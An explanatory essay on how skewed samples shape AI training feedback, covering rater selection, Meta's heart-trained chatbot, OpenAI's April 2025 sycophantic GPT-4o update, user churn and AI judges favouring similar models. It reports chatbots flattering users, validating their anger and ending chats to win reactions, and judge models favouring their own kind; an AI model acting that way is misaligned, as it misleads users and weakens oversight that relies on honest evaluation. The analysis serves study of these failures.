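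Even a test that selects for similarity may be appropriate, depending on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as a representative group of the public. A company that wants raters for the first role should test them for agreement with its designers, but that test defeats the purpose if the company wants to learn what a community believes or let the public decide.

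By this standard, InstructGPT's screening was mostly coherent, since Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. But Coyne points out that asking candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood belongs to the evidence role. That question also conflicts with the agreement test, because a candidate who knew that a phrase was insulting in Bangladesh would lose marks for flagging it if the researchers didn't know.

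By Coyne's account, Anthropic instead chose raters in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. This avoided the most direct way of selecting for similarity, though someone still had to decide which conversations were sophisticated. Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each aspect of an answer. A company could then test raters strictly on factual accuracy and leave them free to differ on what is offensive.

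### Dropping the verdicts that raters dispute

Developers can also filter by agreement after hiring, by discarding answers on which raters differ. To test the effect of this, Nie and colleagues had three raters judge which of two chatbot replies was more engaging, for a sample of pairs from real conversations. They then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, every verdict including the conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen verdict for each pair. They used two kinds of reward model, one that scores each reply separately and one that processes both together. The table shows how often each model predicted the raters' choice.

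| Training data | Separate scoring, random verdicts | Separate scoring, unanimous pairs | Joint reading, random verdicts | Joint reading, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All verdicts | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

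Keeping the conflicting verdicts lowered performance by less than one percentage point, even when the test included only pairs on which everyone agreed. So for judgements of this kind, developers gain little by discarding them. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement, and they kept only high-consensus examples in their own image-generation data.

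The unanimous test leaves out disputed pairs, which is where an under-represented group would lose out. The random-verdict test includes them, and its results are a little worrying. Training on unanimous pairs made the separate-scoring model 4 points more accurate on unanimous pairs but didn't change its overall accuracy on the random-verdict test. If half the pairs in that test were unanimous, the model would have become about 4 points worse at predicting verdicts on the disputed half. Nie and colleagues attribute the flat result to noise in single verdicts, and chance could easily explain differences this small. It would be worth repeating the test on disputed pairs alone.

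Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. Raters of the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time, so requiring unanimity would have discarded most of the data. Models trained on every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than models trained on the majority's rating. However, each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating also provided about three times as many ratings, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra data. Nie and colleagues' random-verdict version is a better guide to the effect of keeping disagreement, because it uses only one verdict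 per pair.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Examining a reward model might reveal a skew among the raters whose judgments produced it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models, three of them from OpenAssistant, with data mostly from the third quarter of 2024. Elle gave each model questions from American opinion surveys, had it score every possible answer, and converted the scores into percentages. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups to find which groups each model was closest to.

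The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. One wouldn't expect this from the young graduates in Southeast Asia and the United States who judged answers for OpenAI, although these seven models came from other developers and other data. Overall closeness to people depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and much less similar for education (0.42), so the education finding is one of the less reliable ones.

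Part of this ranking may be an artefact of reward models that give nearly equal scores to every answer. On a yes-or-no question, such a model's scores convert to 50–50. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, it would score 1 for a group that is evenly split and 0.6 for a group that is split 90–10. Groups with mixed views would then look well represented, and groups with strong views would look badly represented. Elle did find that people with more extreme political ideologies, and some religious groups, ranked poorly. One could test for this artefact by checking whether a model that scores all answers equally produces the same ranking.

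Reward models also have tendencies that don't come from raters. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it keeps some of that model's leanings. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

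To test this, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models with identical data and settings, and tracked how highly each ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", and words about achievement, such as "success". With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the gap, and even that wasn't enough when they compared either version with one based on Alibaba's Qwen. A reward model's scores clearly reflect more than its raters' preferences, but the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is uncertain because the test used small models and single words.

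To isolate the raters' contribution, Ali and colleagues trained the same seven language models on ratings from different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared. Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings, and White participants' ratings improved it by 4.7 points more than Black participants' did. For toxicity, women's ratings produced 3.4 points more improvement than men's. Conservative and Black participants had generally given higher marks for emotional awareness, so those two gaps may partly reflect more generous marking rather than different ideas about what a good answer is.

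Raters within each group agreed only modestly about toxicity, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A company that balanced its pool by gender, politics and race would still have to decide how to handle most of the disagreement.

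## Which answers draw a reaction in a live product

People who use a live product choose whether to judge an answer and hardly ever do, while paid raters judge whatever a company gives them. Developers still value users' reactions because they come from the people the product is for. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that trained annotators with written guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. The researchers therefore trained versions of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, partly on users' reactions.

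### From a heart to a reward model

A Meta AI user who likes an answer can press and hold it and choose a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one. Hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly.

Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would come back. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is weak evidence that hearts measure quality, because someone who likes a product will probably both praise it and return to it. A 10-point difference is also huge when the average is 0.1%.

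The reward model learned from a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label, which was 1 if the answer got a heart and 0 if it didn't. An answer could be labelled 0 because the user disliked it, liked it but never used hearts, or didn't know hearts were available. A model can't distinguish these cases without some way of estimating the opinions users didn't give.

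A random million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues added hearted answers until 10% of the examples had hearts. Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every answer, so in principle it raises all the scores without changing their order. It also leaves any skew in place, because the added hearts come from the same sort of people at the same sort of moment as the original ones.

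The skew led the model to give low scores to valid refusals, since users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier. This hardly helped, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward model to compensate.

They also tested whether reactions to single answers can replace the usual comparisons between two answers to one prompt. They took a public dataset of such comparisons from Anthropic, deleted one answer from each pair at random, and trained a model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. This is reassuring about the format of the data, but it has little bearing on selection, because random deletion is harmless and users don't leave hearts at random.

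### What training on hearts changed

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. Each used a helpfulness reward model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The additional weight on the hearts model differed between versions.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in a live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
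| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test randomly assigned users to the three versions and covered at least a million prompts for each. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is 97 hearts per million, with an error range of 7 to 187. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

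The drop in helpfulness is also open to interpretation, because the score comes from a model of annotators' preferences, and Han and colleagues set out to question whether annotators want what users want. But some of the new behaviour would be hard to defend by any standard. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell in every reply.

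These farewells explain little of the 28%, however. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If that still held in the live test, two more farewells in every hundred answers would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Whether the chatbot got better depends on whether people who never leave hearts liked the new tone too. The hearts model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so a rise in its scores is little evidence that the chatbot's answers became more accurate.

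### A signal that predicts itself

Han and colleagues had evidence that the hearts model could forecast how users would react to a new chatbot. They took ten versions that nobody had trained to attract hearts, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the model's average scores with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. Han and colleagues conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for user satisfaction.

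The correlation supports the narrower claim that past hearts predict future hearts. If only some people leave hearts, and only at certain moments, the same skew affects both the scores and the outcome they predict. A developer could therefore predict future hearts accurately and still know very little about users who never leave them.

Suppose that 5% of users leave hearts and the rest never do. A new version raises the share of answers that the first group likes from 50% to 60%, but lowers it from 50% to 45% for everyone else. Hearts rise by a fifth, as a good hearts model would predict, while the overall share of answers that users like falls from 50% to about 46%. The company could not detect this fall from heart data, however many versions it tested.

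Han and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They recommend using the hearts model alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the model alone would give too much weight to "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". Those checks can catch a chatbot that becomes less accurate or less safe, but they don't show what users who don't react think of it.

### When people react, and to what

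Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot characters would give a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or written feedback, and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases.

Users often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The model trained on this feedback therefore scored wordy answers above questions, even though the question may have made the later answer good. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be saying "thank you" or "have a good night", so the model learned to score flattery highly.

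The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied a lot between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose role-play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, image generation gets equal numbers of each, and both tasks get the same number of votes. A model that uses only the task, and not the quality of the answer, can then predict 70% of votes correctly. This shortcut does limited damage when the model compares two answers to the same prompt, because the task is the same for both. It is more harmful when a developer compares scores across prompts, or when a chatbot can get a higher score by steering the conversation towards romance.

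Finally, the models relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer. A user who is already pleased may well give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply.

Despite these biases, the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation ranked versions of the chatbot much as the reward model based on annotators' preferences did. Nie and colleagues concluded that the signals were useful but unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They used the two models only for extra scores when choosing which of several generated answers the chatbot should learn to imitate. They were cautious partly because of a failed release. On prompts from users, a reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The failure shows the risk of optimising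 hard against any learned score, whether or not it is based on user reactions.

Reactions are rare in professional tools too. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one rating for every two developers.

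Nam and colleagues also had a language model look for praise or annoyance in what developers typed next. It found some in about 8% of turns. Unlike the button feedback, these comments skewed negative, by about seven to one. Developers whose code still fails have a reason to write back, while those whose code works can leave. A third of conversations ended after a single prompt, so there was no later message to analyse. Typed comments provided 13 times as many verdicts as the buttons, but they are not necessarily more representative. A company that relied on only one of these sources would misjudge how satisfied its users were.

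The design of feedback tools probably stops some people from giving feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 AI products that asked for feedback. Common problems were that the tools were hard to find, used unclear terms and offered little to the person giving feedback. Users who are patient, familiar with the product or strongly moved by an answer are more likely to get past these obstacles.

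### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

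The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. This diagnosis is the company's own and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

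OpenAI's checks before release missed the sycophancy. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also looked good. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was partly testing the update with the kind of signal that had helped to train it, much as Meta tested its hearts model on hearts. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

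Feedback from a representative sample of users might have led to the same mistake. If most people enjoy flattery in the moment and regret its effects later, then collecting immediate reactions from everyone would still reward it. The episode therefore shows that reactions can mislead, but not how much of the error came from who reacted and how much from what people like at first.

### Why more reactions do not help

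A product that gives a billion answers a week would collect about a million hearts at Meta's rate, and it is tempting to think that so many must be accurate. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the identity that explains why they need not be. The earlier discussion of vaccine surveys used the same identity. Here f is the share of the population that responds:

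error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

As before, ρ is the correlation between people's answers and whether they respond, and σ (written s earlier) is the standard deviation of the answers. To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else. The average answer among those who respond differs from the true average by the covariance between R and the answers, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance here is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Dividing it by f gives the formula, which holds however people came to respond, as long as they report their answers accurately.

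Suppose half of all users are satisfied, 0.1% of users react, and satisfied users react 1.5 times as often as dissatisfied ones. Then 0.12% of satisfied users and 0.08% of dissatisfied users react, so 60% of the reactions come from satisfied users, which overstates satisfaction by 10 percentage points. A random sample of m users has a typical error of 0.5/√m, which is also 10 points when m is 25. The reactions therefore estimate satisfaction about as accurately as a random sample of 25 users would, and collecting a million reactions instead of a thousand would barely improve the estimate.

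Persuading more people to react doesn't help either, unless it also narrows the gap between the two groups:

| Share of users who react | ρ | Share of reactions from satisfied users | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 60% | 25 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 60% | 25 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 60% | 25 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 60% | 25 |

In the last row, 96% of satisfied users and 64% of dissatisfied users react, and the result is still wrong by 10 points. More reactions make the result look more precise but don't correct the error. Meng writes, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With a million reactions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.1 points around the wrong answer.

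The table also shows that a rise in ρ need not mean that the way people enter a sample has changed. *Big data, big problems* and the critics of the Facebook survey agree on this point. In the table, ρ increases more than sixtyfold while satisfied users remain 1.5 times as likely to react. A developer therefore can't assume that ρ measured in one product will be the same in another with a different reaction rate. The ratio between the two groups' reaction rates is easier to interpret.

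If that ratio stays the same across versions of a chatbot, reactions can still rank the versions correctly. When true satisfaction rises from 50% to 60%, the satisfied share of reactions rises from 60% to 69%. This may be why Nie and colleagues found that ranking versions by thumbs gave similar results to ranking them by annotators' judgments. But training on reactions rewards anything that raises the ratio. If warmer farewells made satisfied users twice as likely to react as dissatisfied ones, the satisfied share of reactions would rise from 60% to 67% even if nobody were more satisfied.

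Correlations as small as those in the table occur in practice. Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The vaccine surveys described earlier are another real case. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, the final version of the study by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a Census Bureau survey as well as the Facebook one. The Census Bureau survey had about 75,000 responses per wave, but its May estimate was 14 percentage points too high, not much better than the Facebook survey's. The small panel's margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organisers recruit by post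 from a list of addresses and provide tablets and internet access to people who have no internet at home.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India. A Facebook-recruited survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people overestimated it by 14. The smaller survey was still inaccurate, so careful design doesn't guarantee a good result. The direction of the error can also vary. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German survey estimates with a benchmark and found that seven of the eight early surveys were too low, whereas most of the significant errors across all 34 were overestimates. A company would therefore have to measure the skew in its feedback repeatedly.

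### Whether willing respondents are more satisfied

The ratio of 1.5 is invented, and measuring a real one means finding out what people who don't react think. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of AI chat users, provides a hint. It reports that 81.4% of the 129 people who finished the questionnaire used AI chat daily, compared with 28.7% of the 108 who completed only part of it. The survey recruited people mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks.

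That gap may be mostly an artefact. Of the 171 people with a listed usage figure, 136 were daily users. Full completers seem to account for 129 of those people and 105 of the daily users, which leaves 42 partial responders, of whom 31 (74%) were daily users. The reported 28.7% is 31 divided by all 108 partial responders, so it appears to count the 66 who gave no usage figure as if they were not daily users. Meta's hearts model similarly gives the label 0 to every answer without a heart.

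Satisfaction with ChatGPT averaged 3.83 out of 5 among 119 full completers and 3.50 among 20 partial responders. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 20 people in one group, only a large difference would have been. If individual scores typically vary by about one point, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The comparison also excludes people who ignored the survey, who might differ more from the full completers than the partial responders did.

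### Which of these effects depend on similarity

If the same users had a different chatbot, say a brisk one instead of a warm one, they would still react at the end of a conversation, overlook a hidden button, withhold praise from a refusal, and react differently to role-play than to image generation. These skews come from timing, the interface or the task. Unlike homophily, they don't depend on a resemblance between the user and the chatbot.

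The hearts from people who enjoy emotional conversations are harder to classify, because they may reflect either habit or similarity. If these people give hearts freely to any chatbot, their habit would make them over-represented, like the popular drinkers in the earlier example, and their taste for warmth would dominate the data even if the chatbot were brisk. If a brisk chatbot drew its hearts from brisk people instead, the selection would be based on similarity, and each chatbot would learn mainly from users who already shared its style. A count of hearts can't distinguish the two, but a company could do so by randomly assigning users to chatbots with different styles and comparing who reacts to each.

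Rewarding agreement comes closest to homophily. Suppose users are evenly split on a question and give a thumbs-up only to answers that share their opinion. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer pleases half of them, while one that guesses each user's opinion and repeats it can please them all. Training on these votes then pushes the chatbot to resemble whoever is using it. This would happen even if every user voted on every answer, so it is closer to a preference for similar friends than to a skewed sample. Giving some voters more weight wouldn't remove it. If agreement also makes people more likely to vote, similarity skews the sample as well. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Such cases would be expected if having more information about a user makes their opinions easier to echo.

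## Users who stay, users who leave and AI judges that resemble the model

A user who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. The company then loses that person's later prompts and reactions, and its next round of training data comes from the people who stayed. They stayed because the system suited them, and a different system would have kept different people, so this is selection by similarity. Departures lower a group's exposure in the formula for representation, because they change who is in the pool before anyone decides whether to press a feedback button.

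### How a small lead grows

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a company that keeps retraining a system on its current users. Let λ be the number of users in one group, R the group's average loss (a measure of how badly the system serves it), ν(R) the share of the group that stays at that loss, and b the number of newcomers per round. Then

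next λ = λ × ν(R) + b

In each round, the company sets the system to minimise the average loss over its current users. A bigger group has more weight in that average, so the system fits that group better and more of its members stay.

In one of the paper's examples, one group of users wants a setting of −1 and the other wants +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the actual setting and the one they want, so the average loss is lowest when the setting is the mean of what current users want. The share of each group that stays is e^(−loss). Suppose that −1 stands for short chatbot answers and +1 for long ones. The chatbot starts with 600 users who want long answers and 400 who want short ones, and 100 newcomers of each kind join every round. The first setting is (600 − 400)/1,000, or 0.2.

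| Round | Want long answers | Want short answers | Setting | Long-answer users who stay | Short-answer users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.20 | 53% | 24% |
| 2 | 416 | 195 | 0.36 | 67% | 16% |
| 3 | 377 | 130 | 0.49 | 77% | 11% |

After two rounds of departures, the share of users who want short answers has fallen from 40% to 26%, although half of all newcomers want them. The setting eventually approaches +1, where 98% of users who want short answers leave after one round.

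The company's own figures would look encouraging. Average loss among current users falls from 0.96 to 0.87 to 0.76 because the people with the highest losses keep leaving. Among newcomers, who are evenly split, average loss rises from 1.04 to 1.13 to 1.24.

Starting with equal groups doesn't prevent this. If both groups have settled at the same size, a small chance excess in one of them grows by about 10% a round. Newcomers counteract this growth. With a retention curve of this kind, the groups would stay balanced if fewer than about 28% of users stayed at the middle setting, because most users in any round would then be new. But in the model, newcomers arrive in fixed numbers. If users recruit their friends, ordinary homophily will skew the mix of newcomers as well.

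Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English. Each of 1,000 online workers copied out ten tweets from one dialect group, then reported whether they would keep using the system. The researchers fed these answers into the model to simulate the loop. They therefore didn't observe anyone leaving, and the workers were copying tweets in a dialect they may not write in themselves.

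The same simulation tested a training method that gives extra weight to the examples a system handles worst. This raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%. The method doesn't require a record of who belongs to which group, but it can also give extra weight to junk data, because a system handles that badly too.

### When people can switch systems

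People who leave one system often go to another. In Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, several companies each retrain on their own users while groups of users shift towards whichever system serves them better. The analysis uses the total loss over all groups i and systems j:

total loss = Σ (size of group i) × (share of group i using system j) × (loss of group i with system j)

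This total never rises, because users lower it when they switch to a better system and companies lower it when they improve the fit for their current users. Dean and colleagues prove that in a stable outcome each group uses a single system, except in fragile cases where two or more systems suit a group perfectly.

If equal numbers of users want long and short answers, a single chatbot can't get the average loss below 1. With two chatbots, one set slightly above 0 and the other slightly below, the groups separate, the settings move to +1 and −1, and the loss falls to zero. Each company's data then represent its own users perfectly but are completely unrepresentative of the public. This is harmless, and even useful, if those users are the people the company means to serve, as when teenagers abandon a chatbot meant for nurses.

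Sorting can also get stuck in a bad arrangement. In an invented case similar to one in the paper, 45% of people want a setting of 0, 45% want 1 and 10% want 5. The best arrangement of two systems puts one at 0.5 for the two large groups and the other at 5, for an average loss of 0.225. But if one system starts out serving only the people at 0 and the other serves everyone else, the second system settles at about 1.7. The people at 1 would lose more by switching, so they stay, and so do the people at 5, whose loss is 10.7. The average loss is 1.3, nearly six times the minimum, and no group or company can improve its own position alone.

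Adding systems lowers the total loss in the paper's simulations but leaves some groups worse off. These results all come from theory and simulation. One simulation used Californian census data, and in it six racial groups sorted themselves among three systems that predicted commuting times.

The model's loss also includes only what users object to. If people want a chatbot that shares their politics, one left-wing and one right-wing chatbot would give a low total loss, and both companies would get excellent feedback, even if each chatbot repeated its own side's factual mistakes.

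### Whether people choose chatbots by politics

The evidence on this is thin. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, an undated report by a market-research firm, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the ranking of chatbots was much the same whatever people's politics. That is some evidence against strong sorting, but it comes from only one commercial survey.

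Other surveys measure AI use at work or opinions of AI companies, rather than which chatbot people choose. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared when they accounted for education, industry and occupation, so it seems to reflect people's jobs more than their politics. The Washington Times (2026) reports a poll in which Republicans' views of AI companies have improved since 2024 while Democrats' have worsened.

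Sorting by age is easier to see. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. For Meta AI, the figures were 14% and 10%. The two companies therefore hear from quite different age mixes, though this may be because of where people come across each product, not because users resemble it.

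Small samples are one obstacle to better evidence. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March, 5% had used Grok in the past week and 3% had used Claude. That is about 100 and 60 people, so any estimate of the party split among Grok's users would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Even a clear split wouldn't show why people chose one chatbot over another. To learn that, a researcher would have to vary a chatbot's political slant at random and see who came back.

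### One model as another's judge

The second case of matching involves AI judges rather than users. Developers often have one language model judge another's answers because this is cheaper and faster than hiring raters. The judge receives a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Careful developers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because many judges tend to pick whichever comes first. Developers can use the verdicts to rank models on a leaderboard or to replace raters' choices in preference data. In another version, the judge checks a single answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

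An AI judge that evaluates every answer leaves no gaps in the data, so any bias towards similar models comes from how it chooses between answers rather than from which answers it sees. The sample becomes skewed later, when developers train on the answers the judge preferred.

To study this bias, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward two models for both being good. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts this kind of agreement:

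similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the same form as Coleman's index for friendships. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, if there are four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.7, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so a high score means the models tend to make the same mistakes.

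Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine AI judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B).

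A judge can produce this pattern without any preference for models like itself. Suppose it marks an answer right whenever it matches its own, and that it is right on 80 questions out of 100. Two candidates are each right on 70, made up of 65 that the judge also gets right and 5 that it gets wrong. On the other 15 questions that the judge gets wrong, the first candidate repeats its mistakes and the second makes different ones. The judge gives the first candidate 80 and the second 65, so shared mistakes alone create a 15-point gap between two equally accurate models.

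### Whether the similar models are just better

Capable judges tend to resemble capable models, so some of the 0.84 correlation must reflect quality. When Goel and colleagues held the judged models' accuracy fixed, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

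Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tackle the same problem with four families of open models, each judging answers from all four (though never its own). The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half. But this measure was almost entirely a measure of quality, with a correlation of 0.95. The better method is to hold the judged family fixed and compare judges:

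| Family | Support from its own family's judge | That judge's average support for other families | Obvious measure | Other judges' average support for this family | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 points | 54.4% | +7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 points | 42.1% | +7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. The obvious measure makes the Qwen judge look badly biased and the Yi judge look fair because everyone rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Across the four families, the favouritism averaged 6.7 points. It persisted when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, though the two human judges agreed on only two thirds of items.

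Judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed. The researchers count these cases as ties, so the 6.7-point estimate may well understate the favouritism in the remaining cases. Answers from a judge's own model family were also about twice as predictable to it, per token, as other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. Familiar wording might cause the favouritism, or both might come from something else that related models share.

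Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is the extreme case. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined it on mathematics, coding and factual questions, using pairs in which only one answer was correct. When the two strongest judges picked their own answers on the mathematics questions, they were right more than 95% of the time. A judge that always picked itself would do just as well if its own answer was correct in 95% of pairs, so this result can't show on its own that strong models prefer themselves because they are better. The cases where the judge's own answer was wrong are more informative, and there Qwen2.5-72B still picked itself 86% of the time.

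Even that figure overstates self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise a good answer to it, no matter who wrote the bad answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges favoured the substitute nearly as often, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference was left. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some large models still showed a clear bias. On one test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 points more than the substitutes.

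This is strong evidence against the idea that judges favour their own answers mainly because they wrote them, but much weaker evidence against a bias towards similar models. The substitute answers came from models that had failed the same questions, and a judge that accepts any mistake it would make itself will accept theirs too. The test would then find no self-preference, even though Goel's measure would count the shared mistakes as similarity.

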